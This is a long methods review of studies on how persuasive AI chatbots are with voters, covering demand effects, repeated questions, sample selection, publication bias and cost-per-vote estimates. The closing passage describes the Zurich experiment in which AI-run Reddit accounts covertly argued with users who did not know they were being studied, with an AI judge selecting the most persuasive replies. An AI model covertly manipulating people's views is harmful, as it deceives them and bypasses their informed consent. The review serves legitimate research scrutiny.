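If participants try to please researchers, telling them the hoped-for result should make effects larger. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested this by repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news stories from different outlets. Some first read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, others read the opposite, and a third group read nothing about the purpose.

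The explanations made people more likely to identify the hypothesis later, but the results of the experiments stayed about the same. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. It had no detectable effect among participants from the survey company Qualtrics, who seemed to pay less attention. So some people can produce the result researchers want, but they did so only when paid.

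Some participants might have guessed the hypothesis without help, which would inflate the results even in the group that read nothing. Mummolo and Peterson looked at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment and measured how they responded to the next. The effect was 6 points larger among them than among others, although the difference could easily be due to chance. They made up about 38% of the sample, so at worst they would have inflated the average effect by 2 or 3 points. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that demand effects are unlikely to matter much except in studies of very small effects, which include many studies of political persuasion.

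de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately induced demand in order to put limits on it. If some participants believe the researchers want a high answer and others believe they want a low one, the answer people would give without trying to please anyone should lie somewhere between the two. Across 11 standard tasks, the limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations. The 2017 working paper describes seven experiments with around 19,000 participants.

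Two more recent studies found even less. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could manufacture a result by pushing participants in opposite directions in the two conditions. Even strong pressure didn't eliminate or reverse any of the four effects studied. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) revealed the hypothesis to participants on Prolific, the website where several of the chatbot studies recruited people, and found that knowing it made no detectable difference. One of the experiments tried to change attitudes towards a group, which is fairly close to political persuasion.

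But *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* found an effect across a broader collection of studies. It combined 252 estimates from 52 studies that openly gave participants cues about the expected result. On average, the cues shifted answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.31). The results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89, where a negative effect means that people moved away from what the researchers seemed to want.

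De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence from economics in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

### Whether demand could explain the chatbot results

These figures and chatbot effects have to be on the same scale to be compared. In a recent British chatbot experiment, 0.15 standard deviations equaled 3.7 points out of 100, so one standard deviation was about 25 points.

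| Estimate of demand | Original unit | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case in ordinary survey experiments | 2 to 3 percentage points | Not directly comparable |
| Average limit across 11 tasks | 0.13 standard deviations | About 3 |
| Average in the meta-analysis | 0.21 standard deviations | About 5 |
| Plausible range for a new study | −0.46 to 0.89 standard deviations | About −11 to 22 |

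An average demand effect could explain all of a 4-point shift but only about half of a 10-point shift, though an unusually large one could explain all of either.

These tests may not apply well to chatbots. The 2019 blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* relays the objection that Mummolo and Peterson found no effect only because their participants weren't paying attention. Many people in their surveys did fail to identify the hypothesis even after reading it. People who type replies to a chatbot for several minutes are probably more attentive and better able to please the researchers.

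The purpose of a chatbot study may also be too obvious for this kind of test. Only a third of Mummolo and Peterson's participants identified the hypothesis without being told. If nearly everyone who argues with a chatbot can guess the hypothesis, telling them adds little, and the effect will be the same whether or not they are told, even if everyone is being polite. A better test would tell some participants that the researchers expect the chatbot to fail.

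The chatbot results provide some evidence against large demand effects. In the US presidential experiment by Lin and colleagues, each chatbot moved the average participant by only about 1.4 points. If people routinely added 4 points out of politeness, the effect should have been larger. In the comparison with human persuaders, untrained people moved opinions by 4.7 points and AI by about 13. Participants answered the same questions in both cases, so demand can explain at most 4.7 of the 13 points unless they were more eager to please the AI than a person, and a large difference seems unlikely.

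Neither argument is conclusive. A polite Trump supporter may refuse to give any ground on Trump but concede a few points on a policy they have never thought about. Demand effects would then be largest on unfamiliar policies, where real persuasion should also be largest. On balance, demand could plausibly explain a 4-point effect on a policy but is unlikely to explain most of a 10-point one.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

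Nobody appears to have repeated Mummolo and Peterson's test in a conversation with an AI. The closest experiment is by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, who told some participants what the chatbot was trying to achieve. They assigned 1,500 British adults to one of three groups, all of which talked to the same chatbot about one of 60 policies:

- One group received no special notice, and its support for the policy rose by 12.6 points.
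- Another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and its support rose by 13.1 points.
- The third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the instruction to hide its persuasive goal. Its support rose by only 6.3 points.

The label probably made no difference because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. But revealing the chatbot's instructions halved the effect. If participants had mainly wanted to give the expected answer, they could have learned it from the instructions. Participants who saw the instructions instead argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

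This is evidence against the simplest version of the demand explanation, but it doesn't rule out demand. The notice revealed the chatbot's aim but not the researchers' hypothesis. Some participants may have thought the researchers were testing whether a warning would protect them, and tried to look resistant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from the effect of learning that it had been told to hide that aim, which might annoy people more.

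The result raises a different problem for studies that conceal the chatbot's purpose. According to the replies to referees in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues told participants that they were studying how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. This is a good way to keep participants from guessing the hypothesis, but a campaign can't honestly call its chatbot neutral. Some of the persuasion in the study may therefore depend on trust that voters wouldn't have in a campaign's chatbot, which would be a real difference in conditions rather than an artefact.

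Not every chatbot effect should be halved for this reason, because people can know that a campaign is involved and still be strongly affected. All three of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's groups had learned that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, and two of them still moved by about 13 points.

### Repeated and closely matched questions

Researchers can also influence the result by how closely their questions match the message. In their first experiment on immigration, Chen and colleagues asked participants about the exact tuition policy the chatbot had argued for, and support rose by about 13 percentage points. The chatbot also raised support for giving illegal immigrants government help to pay for college and the same government benefits as citizens.

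As in the Tallahassee newspaper experiment, a large effect on a closely matched question could come from either persuasion or a desire to please. The effects on the other two questions are better evidence of persuasion, because participants would find it harder to produce them just by agreeing with the chatbot's last message.

In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) found that effects were 20% smaller on average when people answered the same question before and after the message than when they answered it only at the end (95% interval about 12% to 29%). They ran six experiments on three samples totalling 13,163 people and randomly assigned participants to answer once or twice. The
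 result is the opposite of what we would expect if asking twice made demand worse by showing participants which answer the researchers are watching.

In one experiment, for instance, some participants learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. Among people recruited through Prolific, this raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points if they were asked only afterwards, but by 6.8 points if they were also asked beforehand. People may stay close to their first answer because they want to seem consistent. The one clear exception to the pattern was an experiment on where to put a clinic for people with opioid addiction, in which asking twice made the effect larger in one sample.

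By this estimate, a chatbot study that finds an effect of 10 points with repeated questions would have found 12.5 with a single question. The correction is uncertain because Jordan and colleagues tested short pieces of text and changes in question wording, not conversations. But it suggests that repeated questions probably don't explain large chatbot effects.

Researchers accept the smaller effects because repeated questions make the estimates much more precise. Jordan and colleagues found that the standard error typically fell by about half, which would otherwise take four times as many participants. An earlier study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston had found the same advantage without detectably smaller effects, and it led many researchers to adopt the design.

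### Ratings, votes and money

A referee for Lin and colleagues' study raised the problem of participants who concede a couple of points without giving anything up. Someone who moves from 100 to 98 on a scale between Harris and Trump will still vote for Trump. The referee asked how many people had switched sides.

Lin and colleagues replied by pointing to their separate question about vote choice. The share choosing Harris rose 2.1 percentage points after participants talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4 points. In Canada and Poland, about 10% of people who initially didn't support the chatbot's candidate switched to that candidate after the conversation. So the ratings didn't move only among people who were certain of their vote.

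Vargiu and Nai, who refereed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* and later wrote a commentary on it, had a more basic objection to its scale. A rating of 50 could mean that someone likes both candidates equally, dislikes both, or doesn't care. Because people place themselves between the two candidates, the scale may also exaggerate the effect of a message that only improved their opinion of one. Separate ratings of each candidate would have shown which opinion had changed.

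Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders. Some of these people would have crossed the midpoint of the scale anyway, because someone who answers 45 one minute may answer 55 the next. The difference of about 16 points between AI and humans is more informative than the 48%, since this random movement should be about the same in both groups.

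Even a survey question about voting measures only what people say they would do. When referees criticized Lin and colleagues for not measuring real behaviour, the team replied that they had deliberately debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing real votes. This was right, but it means that ethical chatbot studies of real elections will have trouble measuring votes. Field researchers can use official precinct results because a campaign, not the researchers, is trying to persuade people.

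Donations are easier to study. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. A desire to please the researcher is a less convincing explanation for donations than for slider ratings, because donors have to give up money. However, donating to a well-known charity is very different from voting for the other party.

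### What the control group does

Some chatbot studies compare a persuasive conversation with an unrelated one, while others compare it with a video or no activity. This choice determines which influences researchers can separate from the effect of the arguments. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the control group watched an unrelated video while the chatbot group typed and read. If chatting on any subject puts people in a more agreeable mood, its influence is counted as part of the chatbot's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this in their comparison with human persuaders by having the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral subject.

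Giving the control group an unrelated chat also makes dropout more equal, because few people would have a reason to leave a control group that did nothing. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, 2,306 of the 2,457 people who answered the opening questions finished, a loss of about 6%. The researchers found no sign that the loss differed between the two chatbots.

Suppose 100 people give a policy an average rating of 50 before discussing it with a chatbot, and the six who quit the conversation had all rated it at 10. Even if the chatbot persuades no one, the remaining 94 average 52.6, which looks like a 2.6-point gain. Researchers can remove most of this error by adjusting for initial ratings, as long as those who quit would otherwise have responded like people with similar initial ratings who stayed.

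Giving the control group an unrelated conversation does not remove demand effects. Participants who hear an argument about tax policy may guess which way the researchers want their opinion to move, while those who have just talked about gardening have no idea. The difference between the groups can therefore still include answers given to please the researchers.

### How persuasive a message seems

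Some evaluations ask people how persuasive a message is instead of measuring their opinions. Chen and colleagues argue that these ratings rarely correlate with how much messages change attitudes, citing a 2018 article by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe.

People can admire an argument without being moved by it. Those who already agree may find it excellent, but they have little room to change. Opponents may dislike an argument's tone but still remember an awkward fact from it. Raters may also be guessing how other people would react. In this invented example, a campaign that relied on ratings would choose the wrong message:

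| Message | Average persuasiveness rating | Average change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Stirring speech | 8 out of 10 | 1 point |
| Dry list of unfamiliar facts | 5 out of 10 | 4 points |

Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI's risk assessment of o1, a model it released in 2024. They write that OpenAI classified political persuasion as a "medium risk" based primarily on raters' perceptions, without experimental evidence that the model changed attitudes. If so, o1's actual effect on voters could be larger or smaller than the ratings suggest.

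Chen and colleagues think Anthropic's 2024 evaluation used a better measure, because it apparently asked people for their opinion before and after they read an argument. But they criticize other parts of the design. Repeat participants were much more common in the group that read human-written arguments than in the groups that read AI-written ones, so the two kinds of argument may not have had comparable audiences.

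### Whether field surveys miss real effects

Measurement problems could also make field effects look too small. Some people misremember or misreport their vote, or tick the wrong box. If these mistakes are equally common in the treatment and control groups, they shrink the effect by a predictable amount:

measured effect = true effect × (1 − share of supporters who report opposing − share of opponents who report supporting)

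If 5% of people on each side give the wrong answer, a true effect of 2 percentage points appears as 1.8. For a 13-point effect to appear as 1 point, the two error rates would have to add up to about 92%, so the answers would be almost random. On a rating scale, purely random errors don't change the average effect, but they make it harder to detect. Noise can therefore explain why one small field experiment finds no effect, but not why the average of many experiments is close to zero when surveys find 13 points.

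Controlled studies have a similar problem with inattention. Mummolo and Peterson point out that many participants in survey experiments never take in the message they see, so the results are closer to the average effect on everyone targeted than researchers usually assume.

Dropout is a more serious problem because it can hide a small effect entirely. Suppose a canvass raises support from 50% to 52%, and half the control group answers the follow-up survey. In the treatment group, half the opponents answer but only 48% of supporters do, perhaps because some feel they have already done enough. Support among those who answer is then 51%, so the measured effect is one percentage point instead of two.

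Field researchers reduce this risk by making the survey seem unrelated to the campaign, as Working America did. Respondents are then less likely to give answers meant to please the canvasser, and people who disliked the canvasser have no obvious reason to skip the survey. Official precinct results avoid both problems, although they can't show which individuals changed their minds.

These surveys also ask people about the same subjects more than once. If that reduces effects by 20%, as it did within a single sitting in Jordan and colleagues' experiments, a true effect of 1.25 points would be measured as 1 point. Correcting for this would not close the gap, and a zero effect would stay at zero.

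Chatbot researchers could separate the survey from the conversation in the same way. They could recruit people for a general opinion survey, then have a different organization invite a random half to talk to a persuasive chatbot and the rest to talk to an unrelated one. They would ask for everyone's opinions in the next round of the survey. Fewer people would take part in the conversation, and some of its effect would fade before the survey. To limit the fading, researchers could send invitations on randomly chosen days, so that some conversations took place the day before the survey. If those people's opinions changed nearly as much as those of participants in ordinary chatbot studies, politeness would be a poor explanation for the large effects.

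## Who takes part and which results are published

People who join survey panels may be easier to persuade than people who don't, researchers may test unusually good messages, and journals may publish mostly experiments that found an effect. Each kind of selection would make persuasion look more effective in controlled studies than in campaigns, even if participants answered sincerely and responded as they would at home.

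### Paid panels and national samples

Many chatbot studies recruit from paid panels such as Prolific. Panel members have good reason to read carefully and follow instructions because researchers can reject careless work. Coppock (2018), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, admitted only workers who had had at least 95% of their earlier tasks accepted. Mechanical Turk workers often complete dozens of academic surveys in a week, and as a group they are more liberal than the public.

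Researchers have tested whether the choice of participants matters by running the same experiments on paid panels and on national samples. *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) reports 20 such comparisons, in which the effects in the two samples had a correlation of 0.75. Coppock used Mechanical Turk to repeat 12 earlier studies on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the death penalty. Across 40 effects, the correlation with the original results was 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original studies, 18 were significant again, all in the same direction.

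For three of the studies, Coppock also collected a new national sample. Its results correlated with the originals at 0.85, compared with 0.90 for Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk therefore reproduced the original results about as well as a second national sample, although both figures are based on only ten effects. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, repeated 27 experiments with 101,745 responses and again found very close agreement.

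This is probably because most of these messages had similar effects on different kinds of people. If an argument moves everyone by 3 points, a sample with too many liberals or too few pensioners still produces the right estimate. Results from different samples agree less when a message affects some groups more than others. Coppock cites a 2014 study by Yanna Krupnikov and Adam Seth Levine, who tested messages expected to have such uneven effects. The correlation between their results on Mechanical Turk and in another online sample was only 0.41.

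Some chatbot effects also vary between groups. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, Trump supporters moved further towards Harris than Harris supporters moved towards Trump. Researchers can correct for a sample with too many Democrats by giving the Republicans more weight, but weighting can't correct for a willingness to spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot, because everyone in the sample has it.

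### People who don't take surveys

A paid panel and a national survey can produce similar estimates of a message's effect that are both wrong for the public, because everyone in them agreed to take a survey. Suppose 10% of the public is willing to take surveys, and a message moves these people by 10 points and everyone else by 4. Both samples would then show an effect of about 10 points, while the average effect across the public would be 4.6.

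| Who is in the sample | Share keen on surveys | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid panel | 100% | 10.0 |
| National survey | 80% | 8.8 |
| Whole public | 10% | 4.6 |

The two surveys differ by about one point, but both find roughly twice the effect the message would have on the public. If every message worked two and a half times as well on people who are keen to take part, the correlation between the two surveys would be 1, and researchers would have no sign that both were overestimating the effects.

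Some evidence indicates that reluctance matters less than this. About 6% of the Americans whom the research organization NORC invites to its survey panel join after the first letters and calls. NORC then pursues a random selection of the others with larger payments and home visits, and about 28% of them join. Across 50 survey experiments between 2017 and 2020, average effects on these reluctant members were nearly the same as on members who had joined after the first letters and calls. Still, most of the people NORC pursued never joined, and nobody knows how they would have responded.

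The comparisons also don't test the effect of the setting. In Coppock's replications, both samples saw almost exactly the same material under forced exposure and answered the same questions.

Talking to a chatbot requires more of participants than reading a paragraph. One referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* suggested that people who choose to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be more open to new arguments. Another referee raised the same concern about people who stay until the end of the conversation.

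Chen and colleagues judged from chat transcripts alone that panel members were more persuadable or more willing to engage. They didn't measure how much the chatbot changed the opinions of people recruited through Meta. In the first survey experiment, the median participant typed about 100 words over four turns, while most people who came through the paid Meta ad typed nothing. But the Prolific participants had accepted a paid task with a survey built around it, which may explain why they typed more. People who type more also aren't necessarily easier to persuade.

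Willingness to take surveys can't explain the whole gap, because many field experiments also depend on it. Working America's canvassers visited voters who had already enrolled in an online survey, yet persuaded hardly any of them in late 2016. These voters weren't professional survey-takers and hadn't agreed to discuss politics on their doorsteps. But if willingness to answer surveys were enough to make people persuadable, the canvassers should have had more success.

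Campaigns also choose which voters to contact, and Kalla and Broockman point out that their averages describe those voters. A campaign that is good at finding persuadable voters should have a larger effect on them than it would on the public, which would narrow the gap with controlled studies.

### Choosing the strongest message

Researchers who want to know how persuasive something can be have good reason to test the best version they can find. Chen and colleagues picked the teacher's video for its past success. They based the chatbot's instructions on training materials from earlier experiments on persuasive conversations, and they ran four pilot studies and read the transcripts to judge whether the chatbot seemed persuasive.

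A message that researchers choose for its good past results will usually do worse the next time. Suppose they test ten messages with an average true effect of 3 points, and each test has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2 points. The table shows what to expect from the message that does best.

| | All ten messages equally good | True effects vary (standard deviation 2 points) |
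|---|---|---|
| Winner's effect in the first test | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Winner's effect in the next test | 3.0 | 5.2 |

If the messages are equally good, the one that did best in the first test did so by chance, and on average its next result will be the same as any other message's. If they differ, it is probably better than the rest, but by less than the first test suggested.

When the messages differ, the drop from 7.4 to 5.2 points is an artefact, and researchers can avoid it by using only the result of the new test. The remaining 2.2-point advantage over the average message is real, but campaigns benefit from it only if they know which message to use. Chen and colleagues measured the video's effect in a new experiment, so luck in the earlier research didn't inflate their estimate. But the video was unusually good, so most ads would probably do worse.

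Some campaigns test their ads in surveys, but others have to rely on judgement. Broockman and colleagues found that this judgement is poor (*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, 2024). Chen and colleagues cite the article as evidence that experts are overconfident when they estimate persuasiveness. In the example, a campaign that chose no better than at random would gain 3 points on average instead of 5.2.

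The results of field experiments depend partly on choices the campaign makes, such as who writes its scripts. At Working America, the same staff researched and wrote all the scripts, using an approach the organization had developed over several elections. Kalla and Broockman consider this a strength, because the experiments measure what a real campaign achieves rather than what academics achieve when they imitate one. They accept that campaigns might develop more effective messages.

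Choosing better ads would probably close only a small part of the gap for candidates, because the archived ads that Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed differed little in how well they worked.

### How selective publication inflates effects

If researchers write up only the experiments that worked, or journals accept only those, the average published effect will be too large. The problem is worst when samples are small, because a small experiment needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance. For example, if many teams test a message with a true effect of 2 percentage points, and only those that find a significant gain publish their results, the average published effect will be larger than 2 points.

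| People in each group | Standard error (points) | Share of experiments published | Average published effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 2.0 | 17% | 5.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 98% | 2.0 |

In the smaller experiments, an estimate must be at least 3.9 points to be significant, so every published estimate is at least about twice the true effect of 2 points. Small samples cause this bias only when nonsignificant results go unpublished. If every team published its result, the average would be 2 points in both rows.

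Researchers rarely know which results go unpublished. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, could find out for nudges, which are small changes in how organizations present a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. Two American "nudge units", one working with federal agencies and the other mostly with city governments, gave them the results of every trial the units had run since 2015. The paper compares 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals.

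The average nudge increased the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in journals and by 1.4 points in trials run by nudge units. The published trials were also much smaller, with a median of 484 people in each treatment group compared with 10,006 in the units' trials.

The published results showed clear signs of selection. In nine of the papers, the strongest result was fairly close to the threshold for significance but above it, while in only two was it similarly close but below. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers and journals were ten times less likely to write up and publish a trial if it had no significant result. Without this selection, they calculate, the average in the journals would have been 3.9 points:

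share of the gap due to selective publication = (8.7 − 3.9) ÷ (8.7 − 1.4) = 66%

DellaVigna and Linos round this to about 70% in their summary. They attribute most of the rest to differences between the nudges, because the published ones more often involved face-to-face contact or changed how people chose between options.

The 70% figure is uncertain because the estimate of 3.9 points has a standard error of 1.9, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to more than 7. The two explanations also overlap. When DellaVigna and Linos adjusted only for the features of the nudges, the gap also shrank by about two-thirds, from 7.3 points to 2.4. Trials with face-to-face contact tend to be small, so it is hard to tell whether they find large effects because personal contact works or because only the trials that found large effects by chance get published.

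These trials measured behaviour, such as whether people got vaccinated or rejoined a savings plan, rather than political attitudes, so researchers can't simply cut the effects in persuasion studies by the same proportion. But both sets of trials took place in the field, so a sixfold gap can arise without any difference between laboratory and field settings.

Reading journals may also lead researchers to expect effects that are too large. Before they knew the results, 66 academics gave a median forecast of 4.0 points for the units' trials, almost three times the true figure. The median forecast from 28 people who worked on nudges in practice was 1.95 points. Practitioners can evidently judge the average effect of their work well, even if those in politics are poor at picking the best message.

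### Missing results in persuasion research

Selective publication is a weaker explanation for the large chatbot effects. The main studies had thousands of participants, and several were preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly recorded their plans before collecting data. Preregistration doesn't require researchers to publish, but it makes it harder for them to change the main outcome afterwards or abandon a study unnoticed.

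The main effects were also far too large to be due to chance. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot's effect on support for the tuition policy was about 12 times its standard error, and about twice is enough for statistical significance. Even if journals had published only significant results, an estimate this precise would have been almost unchanged. The researchers also reported that their chatbot was no better than ordinary campaign ads, a kind of result that selective publication tends to hide.

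The argument is less reassuring for small subgroups. The 14.8-point effect of a chatbot on strong opponents of the Massachusetts psychedelics measure was estimated from 99 people, and judging by its confidence interval, an effect below about 9 points would not have been statistically significant. Even if researchers report every result, commentators can introduce selection by picking out the most striking ones. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* asked for a statistical correction because the study had examined several outcomes without predicting the direction of each effect.

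Some field experiments on campaigns also go unpublished. Kalla and Broockman heard from other researchers about at least five unpublished null results. To look for signs of more, they checked the 29 estimates for contact in the last two months of a general election. If campaigns had no effect and researchers published everything, one or two of these estimates should be statistically significant by chance, and two were. Slightly fewer estimates than expected were very close to zero, which suggests mildly selective publication.

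One of the two significant results came from a state or local candidate's own door-to-door visits, which had an estimated effect of 20.7 points (interval 0.3 to 41.1). An experiment this imprecise can reach significance only if its estimate is above about 20 points, so the result is weak evidence of what such visits usually achieve. Including the unpublished null results would pull the average effect of campaign contact closer to zero, and so slightly widen the gap with controlled studies.

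## Estimating a chatbot's effect outside the study

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and has a chatbot talk to everyone who replies. To forecast how many votes this would gain, the campaign can multiply five numbers:

votes gained = people contacted × share who engage × immediate effect on vote choice × share of the effect that lasts × allowance for artefacts and rival messages

The campaign knows how many people are on its list. Data on the share who engage come from real outreach, though mostly from reports by campaigns and their vendors. Researchers have measured the immediate effect and how much of it lasts, but among paid participants. The allowance is a guess, because nobody has measured how much of a chatbot's effect is an artefact or how much of it a rival chatbot would undo.

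| Term | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Campaign's list |
| Share who engage | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2% | Ads and texts, 2025 and 2026 |
| Immediate effect (points) | 1 | 1.3 | 5 | Survey answers about voting |
| Share that lasts | 33% | 50% | 80% | Follow-up surveys, with a guess for shorter delays |
| Allowance | 50% | 70% | 90% | Guess |
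| Votes gained | 7 | 68 | 720 | |

The high forecast is about 100 times the low one, although no single term differs between them by more than a factor of five. Even the high forecast is only 0.07 percentage points among the people contacted.

The middle value for the immediate effect is roughly what each chatbot achieved in Lin and colleagues' US presidential experiment. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, gave reporters a larger figure, saying that about one in 25 Americans had switched candidates, according to AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). That figure would be about three times too high as an average effect on everyone, because it seems to count only people who didn't support the chatbot's candidate at the start, and it is a before-and-after change.

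Text messages may also be less persuasive than the web pages used in most studies. Tom Carroll, who runs the AI texting firm Convos, told KERA News that the era of the long political text was over, and his firm's bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. CBS News reports that they discuss only material the campaign has supplied. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and moved opinions by about 14 points. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 claims and its effect fell by 4 points, or about 30%. A forecast for texting could therefore reasonably use 70% of the effect found on a web page.

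### Losses counted twice

A forecast with more terms can more easily count the same loss twice. A discount factor that comes from comparing surveys with real campaigns already accounts for people who never noticed the message, effects that fade, and survey answers meant to please the researchers. If a forecaster multiplies by a factor of 14% and also by the share of people who engage and the share of the effect that lasts, the estimate could be up to seven times too small.

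The allowances for fading and for rival messages also overlap. Lin and colleagues' American participants spent the month before their follow-up survey in the middle of a presidential campaign, so they must have heard a good deal from the other side. One third of the effect remained at the follow-up, and that figure already reflects those messages. An extra allowance for rival messages makes sense only if the opposition would be stronger than it was in 2024, for instance because it had its own persuasive chatbot.

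Delayed measurements also remove some artefacts, because a participant who raises a rating to please the researchers has less reason to do so in a new survey months later. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument about the small effect they still found after five to ten months. A forecast based on a delayed effect should therefore subtract less for the wish to please than one based on answers given a minute after the conversation.

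### What a persuaded voter costs

In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of winning a vote with a chatbot and with ads. They started from the effect remaining five weeks after their first immigration experiment, about 5 points for both the chatbot and the video.

For the ads, they asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners how well such a survey result would carry over to YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. Twelve replied. Their median estimate was that the real effect would be about 14% of the survey effect, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

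Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, because field experiments often find minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. The 5-point effect then shrinks to 0.05 points, or one vote for every 2,000 times someone sees the ad. Practitioners told them that such ads had cost about $50 per 1,000 impressions in the 2024 election, or 5 cents each:

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per vote

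They did not discount the chatbot's effect at all, so one conversation in 20 wins a vote. The cost then depends on how the campaign finds people to talk to:

- Unpaid Meta ads cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With about 5 cents per conversation to run the AI, that is $3.68 per conversation and $74 per vote.
- Meta ads that offered a gift card cost $96.35, plus $168 for the cards, and produced 102 conversations. That is $2.64 per conversation and $53 per vote.
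- Conversations on Prolific cost about $2.39 each, or $48 per vote.

On these figures, chatbots are cheaper per vote than ads, but this depends on using a discount factor of 1% for one and 100% for the other. The table shows the cost per vote with other discount factors, all applied to the 5-point effect.

| Method | 1% | 14% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $100 | $7 | $1.67 | $1 |
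| Chatbot, unpaid Meta ad | $7,360 | $526 | $123 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid Meta ad | $5,280 | $377 | $88 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $4,780 | $341 | $80 | $48 |

If the experts' median discount factor of 14% applies to both methods, ads cost about $7 per vote and a chatbot that relies on unpaid Meta ads costs $526. A conversation obtained this way costs about 74 times as much as one ad impression, so it is more cost-effective only if its effect is more than 74 times as large. With the factor for ads at 14%, the chatbot would cost more per vote even if its own factor were 100%.

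The price of the ads matters almost as much. In Google's data, ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 impressions. At those prices, they would cost between $5 and $16 per vote even with a discount factor of 1%, and would again be cheaper than the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a bounding exercise, and their assumptions suit that purpose. They wanted to know whether chatbots threaten elections much more than ordinary campaigning does. If chatbots are only somewhat cheaper even under assumptions that favour them this heavily, they probably don't pose a much greater threat. But Chen and colleagues also call the 0.05-point effect of ads their best guess, which is hard to defend when the median expert's answer implies an effect 14 times as large.

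The "per vote" figures are also too low for both methods, because the 5 points measure a change in support for a tuition policy rather than a change in votes. If only one in 20 of the people persuaded also changed their vote, every figure in the table would be 20 times as high. The ranking would stay the same as long as that proportion was the same for ads and chatbots.

### Why ads and chatbots need different factors

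Much of the experts' discount for ads must come from inattention. Even when viewers can't skip an ad, they can look at another screen or leave the room, whereas Chen and colleagues told their participants to watch carefully. Someone who replies to a chatbot is reading at least some of what it writes. The cost per conversation also already includes showing the Meta ad to the thousands of people who ignored it. Applying the full 14% to the chatbot would therefore count some of the inattention twice.

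But a factor of 100% is too high, because it assumes that people who respond to an ad on Facebook are as persuadable as paid participants on Prolific. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the transcripts suggest otherwise. Their $53 estimate also counts every conversation in which the user made at least one statement, while the typical survey participant took four turns. Counting only conversations with at least two statements raises the estimate to about $73. The right factor for chatbots is probably between 14% and 100%, but the experts answered only about video ads.

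The experts may also have already allowed for fading. If they had, their 14% should apply to the immediate 13 points rather than to the 5 points left after five weeks. The effect of an ad would then be 1.8 points instead of 0.7, and the cost per vote would fall below $3.

The methods also differ in scale. YouTube estimated that a month of ads could reach 42 million people, which Chen and colleagues convert to 21,000 votes. At 14%, the total would be 294,000. Talking to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would win 5,500 votes at full effect. Showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million adults would win 57,000 votes at full effect, or 8,000 at 14%. The Meta figures may be too high for a political campaign, because people respond more readily to universities than to campaigns.

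The study appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026 with nearly the same result. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the journal version's estimates as $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. The first experiment has 5,150 participants in the journal version, compared with 5,198 in the 2025 version. These small changes don't affect the objection to the discount factors.

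### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes four months of replies by AI-run accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their view, even in part, award the commenter a "delta". For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher reviewed it for harmful content.

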